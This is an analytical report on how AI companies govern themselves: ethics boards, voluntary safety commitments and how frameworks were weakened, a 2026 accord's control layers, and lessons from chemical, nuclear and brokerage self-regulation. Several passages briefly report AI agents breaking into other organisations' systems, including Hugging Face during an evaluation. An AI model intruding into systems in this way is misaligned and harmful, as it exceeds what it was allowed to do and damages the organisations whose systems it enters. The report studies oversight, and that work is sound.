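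Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 industry practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many described reactive work, prompted by bad press or a customer's complaint. Measuring the value of the work was a recurring problem. A product team can show that a new feature raised sales by 2%, but a responsible-AI specialist who prevented a scandal has no comparable figure, because the scandal never happened. Companies that judge staff by numbers will therefore tend to undervalue this work, even if their leaders want it done.

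Launch pressure is most prominent in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, for which Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed around two dozen people who worked on AI ethics. Because companies organised their work around product launches, a person who raised a concern late looked like an obstacle. Ethics staff usually couldn't order changes, so they depended on good relations with product teams and on supportive managers, and they could lose both in the frequent reorganisations. Pressing a concern was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

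Ordinary engineers face similar limits. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Even relatively well-placed engineers often lacked the power to resolve the concerns they raised, and worries about money or job security made some less willing to press those concerns.

The public cases fit these studies well. The ethics team that Microsoft abolished had faced pressure to launch products, and Google has repeatedly moved its reviewers around. Sponsors of ethics work also leave. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* called this the latest in a string of departures by the company's safety leaders.

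The interviews are limited as evidence about boards because the samples are small, the volunteers may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and most interviewees belonged to staff teams, not boards. The interviews also predate most of frontier developers' current oversight bodies. A committee that can veto a release, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, might avoid some of the problems interviewees described, but it would still depend on staff who feel able to report bad news.

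### Ethics washing or quiet influence?

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing believe that boards mainly make companies look good. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued that companies often turn to ethics to avoid binding rules. On this view, a weak board is worse than none, because legislators feel less need to act once a company has announced a panel of respected professors.

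Some of the record supports the charge. OpenAI promoted its well-being council and its erotica plan on the same day, Axon skipped a consultation that its own principles required, and DeepMind's panel ended soon after it asked the most uncomfortable question. But a cynical company would have chosen people less likely to criticize it. Huppert's panel at DeepMind published criticism for two years, and Friedman's board at Axon voted against the company. These companies seem to have wanted real advice as long as it did not conflict with something they wanted more.

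Defenders reply that boards mostly work in private and early. For example, an engineer might drop a risky feature after one awkward conversation, and the public would never learn that the feature existed. Managers may also avoid proposing things they know the board would reject. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against dismissing all ethical work in companies because some of it is for show.

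The defence is plausible, and Microsoft's lost sales and Bard's pronouns are what one would expect if it were true. But it fits a useless board equally well, because a board that never changes anything also leaves no trace. Outsiders should therefore give a company only modest credit for influence that it describes but does not document, particularly when it could easily do so.

### Records that would settle it

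The most useful record would be a dated log of what the product team planned before each review, what the board advised, and what the company released. Companies almost never publish the original plan, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the board changed the plan or just approved it.

It would also help if companies published totals for each outcome, which they could do without revealing trade secrets. Google's 500 reviews and Microsoft's 900 referrals measure only how busy the reviewers were. If, of 500 reviews, 430 led to no change, 60 led to added safeguards, eight led to a delay and two stopped the product, the system would be working, although a reader would want to know whether the 60 safeguards were substantial. If all 500 led to no change, either the projects needed none or the reviewers had no influence.

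Companies object that publicity would make the advice more timid, because board members may hesitate to write a blunt warning that could later appear in a lawsuit. This concern is reasonable for a company already facing several lawsuits. Delaying publication by a year or two would reduce the problem, as would letting an outside auditor read the full log and publish only the totals. Meta already meets a more demanding requirement for social media. It has to respond publicly to its Oversight Board's recommendations, normally within 60 days, so anyone can compare the advice with the response.

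### When companies follow the advice

The clearest pattern is that companies made changes when little of their business was at stake. Axon gave up a feature it was not yet selling, Microsoft withdrew one with weak science behind it, and OpenAI reworded its alerts to parents. By contrast, the OpenAI council's warning about erotica threatened a feature that Altman expected to bring growth and revenue, and DeepMind's reviewers asked about the structure of the whole business.

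Timing matters nearly as much, because advice is easier to take before a chief executive has promised the product in public. Smith and Altman both made their promises before their advisers could object effectively. A simple remedy would be to bar executives from announcing a product in a sensitive category until the board has given its opinion. Axon broke a very similar rule, so breaking this one would need to have a consequence, such as giving the board the right to publish its opinion at once.

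Successful advice has also tended to be specific. A company can accept advice such as "be clearer about your relationship with Alphabet" and change very little, which is harder to do with "Do not put face recognition on body cameras".

Finally, boards do better with allies. Axon's board gained press attention through resignations, and OpenAI's advisers were on the same side as investors and engineers. These patterns are uncertain because they come from a handful of cases that became public for unusual reasons, and a low cost and a strong ally often occur together. They do suggest that an advisory board is least able to help when people most want one, which is when a dangerous product is nearly ready, very profitable and popular with everyone else at the company. That is the main argument for giving some body a veto, or for letting bodies such as Anthropic's trust choose directors who would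 use their own veto.

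## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Voluntary commitments are public, unlike most advice from ethics boards, so outsiders can try to check whether companies kept them. The record so far is uneven. The leading developers have published evidence for most of what they promised the White House in 2023. But eight of the twenty companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework had not done so by November 2025. Of seven developers whose revised frameworks were compared, six had weakened more of their existing promises than they had strengthened.

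### How researchers score a promise

Many commitments are too vague to mark as kept or broken. In 2023, for example, companies told the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams, which could mean giving them a bigger budget or a veto over launches. Researchers therefore split each promise into smaller items, decide what evidence would satisfy each item, and search the company's published documents for that evidence. A company's score is the share of items it satisfies.

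Take an invented developer, Larkfield, which has made three promises that a researcher splits into ten items.

| Promise | Items | Items with public evidence | Items Larkfield really meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Protect models from theft | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Report publicly on each model | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Larkfield's score is 6 out of 10, or 60%, while its true figure is 70%. The two are close only because two errors partly cancel out. The score is too high on testing, because Larkfield announced that outside experts had tested its model but gave them two days, which was too short to find much. It is much too low on security, because Larkfield has two good defences against theft that it doesn't publicize.

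A promise that does not apply to a company can also distort its score. Suppose Larkfield also promised to label the images its models produce, but its models produce only text. If the researcher splits this promise into four items and awards full marks because Larkfield has no unlabelled images, its score rises to 10 out of 14, or 71%, although it has done nothing new.

### The 2023 White House commitments

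Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-made audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

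*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. Two of them separately scored all sixteen companies on every item and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so the scores are now two years old.

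OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 items, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Some of the high scores can easily be explained without the commitments. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which sellers have reason to do anyway. The average score for marking AI-made audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies did not make such models, and many got their scores the way Larkfield did. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is still good.

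The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. At least ten of the sixteen companies published nothing that satisfied any of the three security items. Not publishing is easier to excuse here than in other areas, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief, and some of the sixteen largely do not develop models. But at least one company satisfied each item, so the others could probably have published more.

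The researchers also scored leniently in places, giving credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Even so, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

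The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped them earn one of the 30 items, for taking part in a channel that shares information on risks, and perhaps a second, for sharing information with other companies. Together these account for at most seven points of the 34-point gap. Most of the rest is probably due to selection, since the Forum admits only companies that already have a record on safety, and the commitments suit companies that build powerful general-purpose models better than they suit Salesforce or Adobe.

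Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, averaging 69% compared with 45%. But six of the seven July signatories are the Forum's current members, so this is largely the same finding.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

Sixteen companies signed a further set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the number later rose to twenty. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set.

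The promise to publish a framework is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a framework is public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), had published nothing by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The number that have published seems not to have changed since then. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, found frameworks from twelve developers in September 2026.

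A company can keep this promise by publishing a weak document, so other researchers have graded what the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

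These marks are much lower than the White House scores, but the two studies measure different things. Anthropic's 80% in the White House study means that it had published some evidence for most of a list of fairly loose promises. Its 34% here means that its framework falls well short of what a nuclear operator might have to write down. An industry only a few years old would probably do badly on that test, and some of the methods it would need do not exist yet.

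It is fairer to compare AI companies with one another. A developer that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices combined would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so governance needs no scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

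Stelling and colleagues also found that the most important promises were often the vaguest. Many frameworks state that a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, but don't specify who would decide. If the company then continues development, nobody can show that it broke its commitment.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, covers a wider range of conduct in its AI Safety Index. The index gives companies letter grades, and the highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. The overall grade is a poor measure of compliance because it combines kept promises with matters on which a company promised nothing.

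### Late reports and narrow definitions

The White House commitments included a promise to publish a report with each significant new model. Whether a company has kept this promise depends on which releases count as significant, as two cases from spring 2025 show. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its safety information about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its own safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

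OpenAI's reason fits the wording of the July 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model to millions of people without having to publish a report. Google's reason is less convincing, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models of its day and people could use it even though Google called it experimental. A safety report is most useful before or at release, when customers are deciding whether to trust the model. If it comes three weeks later, many people will already have used the model.

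xAI was later still with its framework. It published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and promised a revised version within three months. The new version arrived in August.

A company can also technically keep a promise to test its models while ignoring what its testers say. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. According to Duball's summary, executives called for faster testing in company emails, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A researcher using public documents would still have given OpenAI the point for internal testing.

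OpenAI, however, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Halting a release costs money, so it is better evidence of restraint than a published policy. But OpenAI was under intense public pressure at the time, and it is hard to tell whether an earlier promise influenced the decision.

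### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Companies can change their safety frameworks whenever they like, and most of the large developers have done so. Zhu gathered the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared the old and new text of each promise in twelve revisions by seven of those developers. The comparison leaves out five revisions that Anthropic published with every edit marked. Across the twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing promises, such as changes to who must act, how strong the duty is or what level of danger triggers it. Of these changes, 230 (75%) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document.

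The table gives the figures for seven of the larger revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New promises | How the company explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Announcement in prose |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | List of changes |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Announcement in prose |
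| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | List of changes |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | List of changes |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | List of changes |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation |

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new promises. If these are included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all the changes. Both figures matter, because a company that adds ten promises about record-keeping and removes one about pausing is probably less bound by its framework than before, even though the framework is longer.

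Zhu mainly examined whether companies told readers what they had changed. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, readers could not properly identify 64% of the material changes from the explanation. Companies named the general subject of about half of these changes without saying what had changed or in which direction, and did not mention the rest. Readers could not properly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

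Google DeepMind, for example, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The older version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The newer one compares progress only with "historical rates", without the example of a doubling or the dates. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling research by outsiders and access for governments, but now says it may do so at its discretion. Its list of twelve changes didn't mention this.

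A serious limitation of these numbers is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classifying, and no second person checked it independently. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases himself, and other Claude models reached similar totals. The models agreed well on whether a promise had become weaker but less well on whether the company had properly announced the change, so the findings on weakening are more reliable than those on disclosure. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write a list of changes may emphasize the new parts simply because they are proud of them.

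Companies have given reasons for some of the larger changes. In 2026, Anthropic explained why it had loosened its promises to restrain itself regardless of what other developers did. Its main argument was that the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a similar exception, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to publicly disclose any such change.

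The argument has some force, because a developer that stopped alone would lose customers and influence, and the dangerous model might appear anyway. But it undermines the purpose of a safety framework, which is to settle in advance what a company will do when caution puts it at a disadvantage to competitors. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, also warns that competition erodes commitments in this way.

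Some loosening is surely sensible, because the first frameworks relied on guesses about models that did not exist yet. A company should be able to drop a test that turned out to measure nothing. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment unless it lists each change and gives a reason for it. Anthropic has come closest to doing this. It published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

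### Anthropic's August risk report

The clearest recent case of an outsider checking a company's own account concerns Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the subject.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined internal data from Anthropic. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. METR also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based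 this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

The timing alone does not show that METR forced the admission. A company preparing to sell shares has lawyers reviewing every statement about risk, and Anthropic may already have been reconsidering the matter. Anthropic also avoided conceding that it had misjudged its existing models in August.

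Still, the episode is a better test of honesty than any of the scoring studies. Someone who read only Anthropic's public documents would have given it full marks for publishing a risk report on time. Only someone with access to internal data could find that the report was wrong on an important point. Anthropic deserves some credit for granting that access, which no law seems to have required. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore cannot check the estimate themselves and have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement.

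### What six companies promised in September 2026

The newest voluntary commitments are in the September 2026 accord, which followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg was its main author. He raised the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated a draft before the executives met President Trump on 29 September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support.

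The signatories were Trump, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed on the text. Neither company's reason is clear.

The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

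1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
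4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and sees that the company acts on them.

This design is sensible and familiar from banking. If the people running the controls miss a fault, the internal team may find it, and if managers suppress the internal team's report, the auditor can still report to the directors separately. But the accord set no penalties or dates. Scribner and colleagues reported that Johnson described it to reporters as a "statement of principles".

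In October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force and the six companies agreed the dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan (2026)) sets out the following deadlines.

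| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, budget and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the results |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
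| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the meeting has to happen |

The last item is weaker than the rest. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date, so a company that tried and missed it would still have kept its commitment.

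The accord's deadlines are still an advance on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. On 1 January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap, and a refusal would be informative. However, the deadlines cover only preparations, and a company could meet all five before its auditor had examined any models. The choice of auditor will matter more than the date, because an auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to be lenient. The accord has no published rule on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest.

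### Did the promises change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise without changing its behaviour. If Larkfield was already doing four of its six publicly documented items before it promised anything, its score would still be 60%, but the promise could explain at most two of the ten items. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, so their study cannot distinguish existing practices from those adopted after the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. This would be very useful, but companies have little reason to do it.

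Several of the White House promises probably recorded plans that the companies already had. OpenAI, for example, had already published a safety report on GPT-4, with results from outside testers, in March 2023. The companies also promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and four of the seven announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after signing. Five days is too short to set up an industry association, so they must have been working on it before they signed. The White House may have included the promise because it knew the companies could keep it.

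The Seoul promise is more likely to have changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, but most of the others came later. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with a published or announced framework, and more than half had announced theirs in 2025, the year of the deadline. Companies such as Meta and Amazon might have written one eventually, because laws in Europe and California were also on the way, but a public promise with a date probably made several of them do it sooner.

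The Seoul commitments mainly produced documents. It is much harder to see whether a framework changes decisions about real models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own evaluations, which is encouraging. But these companies might have been just as cautious without a framework, and they choose which delays to publicise.

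The accord offers a better test, because its effect should differ between companies. OpenAI already has a committee of directors that reviews safety, so a meeting in January would change little. Neither Nvidia nor SpaceX has a confirmed committee of this kind. If both have a working one by February, the accord will very probably be the reason. Rugaber and colleagues point out that some signatories had already taken or promised several of the steps, so a list of six companies that all met the deadlines would exaggerate what the accord achieved.

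### Empty words or the first draft of a law?

Critics of voluntary commitments object that each company writes its own promises, decides what they mean and judges whether it has kept them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates frontier developers' commitments as failing on accountability for this reason, and because companies revise them on their own. Others think that promises take the place of better measures. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded to the September accord by arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents.

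Events in Washington give this view some support. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation the government's official response to the worst run of safety failures so far. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, Trump promised not to limit AI development. He would probably have opposed strict rules even without the accord, but it gave him something to cite in opposing them.

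Defenders reply that a promise can become a norm that legislators later write into law. This has already happened to safety frameworks. A few companies experimented with them in 2023, and twenty companies promised in 2024 to have one. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, and to publish and justify any material change within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to keep a framework and send each update to regulators. Legislators and regulators would have found it much harder to demand a framework if no company had ever produced one, and companies could hardly call it impossible after publicly promising it.

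The record therefore does not support calling the commitments empty, but it is less reassuring about the parts that have become law. Both sets of rules require a framework, but they leave most of the thresholds and many of the safeguards to the developer, which can rewrite them. Both also require some explanation of changes, but in Zhu's sample the explanations did not improve after the California law took effect. Readers could not properly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions from before that date and 67% in five revisions from after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law failed, but they suggest that companies can easily satisfy a duty to explain with a few general sentences. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which would take them very little effort.

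The September accord may follow the same route. Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and three of the signatories are already planning their own standards body. A law based on the accord could keep its weaknesses as well as its strengths. If Congress adopted the four steps unchanged, every frontier developer would need an external auditor, but the auditor would report to the company's directors, and neither the public nor regulators would have a right to read the findings.

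## Could AI developers police one another?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic apparently think AI developers could police one another, since they are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to set safety rules for companies like themselves. Other American industries have tried this for decades. Chemical companies wrote a code of conduct with no penalties for breaking it, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and stockbrokers answer to a private body that can put them out of business.

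All such schemes face three kinds of temptation, which Lenox (2004) describes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. In adverse selection, bad performers join to benefit from the other members' good reputation. In moral hazard, a member does less than it promised because nobody checks. In free-riding, a company enjoys the industry's improved reputation while others do the work of improving it.

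### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

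Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

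King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could work without sanctions. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the factories.

The test used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, dividing the pounds released by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A release of 100 pounds of a chemical with a one-pound limit counts as 100, while 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit counts as 1. They then estimated what a factory of a given size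 and product type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each factory on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, with larger factories counting for more.

Members polluted more than non-members to begin with, even allowing for their size and products. After 1990 they also improved more slowly, but this finding is less secure. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a stricter test that relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that they found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster than other companies.

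The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress since joining Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme can explain little of that progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their initial emissions look higher.

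Later evidence on the programme's pollution record is also unfavourable. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and used a statistical method designed to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme.

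The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that auditors can only check a company against the code, so the company can easily pass if the code sets no limit on pollution.

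The industry still promotes the scheme. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so, like the earlier claims, it doesn't show whether members did better than other companies.

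### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: inspection by peers

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's mistakes, since a second accident at any plant might have led the public to demand that all of them close.

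INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators visits each plant to watch crews at work, inspect the equipment and question managers. INPO then grades the plant. Inspectors who run similar reactors themselves are hard to fool. The grades are not public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and few want their peers to see them ranked last.

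Nuclear operators jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the institute's grades when setting premiums, so a poorly run plant costs its owner more each year even if nothing goes wrong. The other operators also have money at stake, because the insurer they own pays for a careless member's accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs both. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO rarely needs to do this, because operators know that if they ignore its private criticism, it may tell the commission.

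The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute's share of the credit is hard to determine because federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox point out that INPO had advantages the chemical industry lacked: fewer companies, less competition between them, and what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

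### FINRA: a private body with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that brokerage firms fund, but its power comes from Congress. A 1938 law let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets. Later amendments made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public. FINRA took on this role in 2007, when two older self-regulators combined.

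The penalties work because membership is compulsory. Self-regulatory organisations of this kind can investigate members, rule on violations, fine firms and exclude them from the market, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, whereas a chemical company could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals.

The SEC, in turn, controls FINRA, as *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes. FINRA writes rules, but the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a significant business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

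The SEC's control has grown over time. The Cato Institute says the agency has gone "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". A self-regulator with real powers therefore tends to become more like a government agency, which may disappoint people who favour self-regulation because it keeps government out.

Even with all these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes several complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of putting the firms that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, a consulting firm, identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

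Simple arithmetic illustrates Bennett's complaint. Suppose a company saves $40 million by skipping a safeguard and has a one in four chance of getting caught. A $5 million fine would cost it $1.25 million on average, leaving it $38.75 million ahead. Obeying the rule would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $160 million. A frontier developer racing to release a model could save far more than $40 million.

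### What an industry needs to discipline its members

The cases suggest five conditions for companies to police one another effectively. First, the companies that can do the damage must be members, and leaving must put them at a disadvantage. Second, the rules must be specific enough to determine whether a company has broken them. Third, someone who understands the work must look inside the company. Fourth, breaking the rules must be worse for a company than following them. Fifth, an outside authority must be ready to act if the industry body does not.

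| | Responsible Care, to 1996 | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | About 160 of 1,500 companies | All US nuclear operators | Nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Three founders, others undecided |
| What the rules specify | Management practices, no pollution limits | Detailed standards for running a plant | Binding rules of conduct | Not yet written |
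| Who checks | The company itself | Peers and institute staff | FINRA's examiners | Certified auditors, perhaps SAFA too |
| Cost of failing | Gentle pressure | Poor grade, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | Fine or expulsion | Undecided |
| Authority behind it | None with a role in the scheme | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | SEC | None planned |

Three cases cannot prove a rule, and the conditions may not all matter equally, but Andrew King has since reached similar conclusions from a wider set of schemes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says effective programmes have pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules.

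### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The companies became interested in a FINRA for AI after the US government began to intervene without one. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed a model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. That month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation, and Google's plan adopted FINRA's structure.

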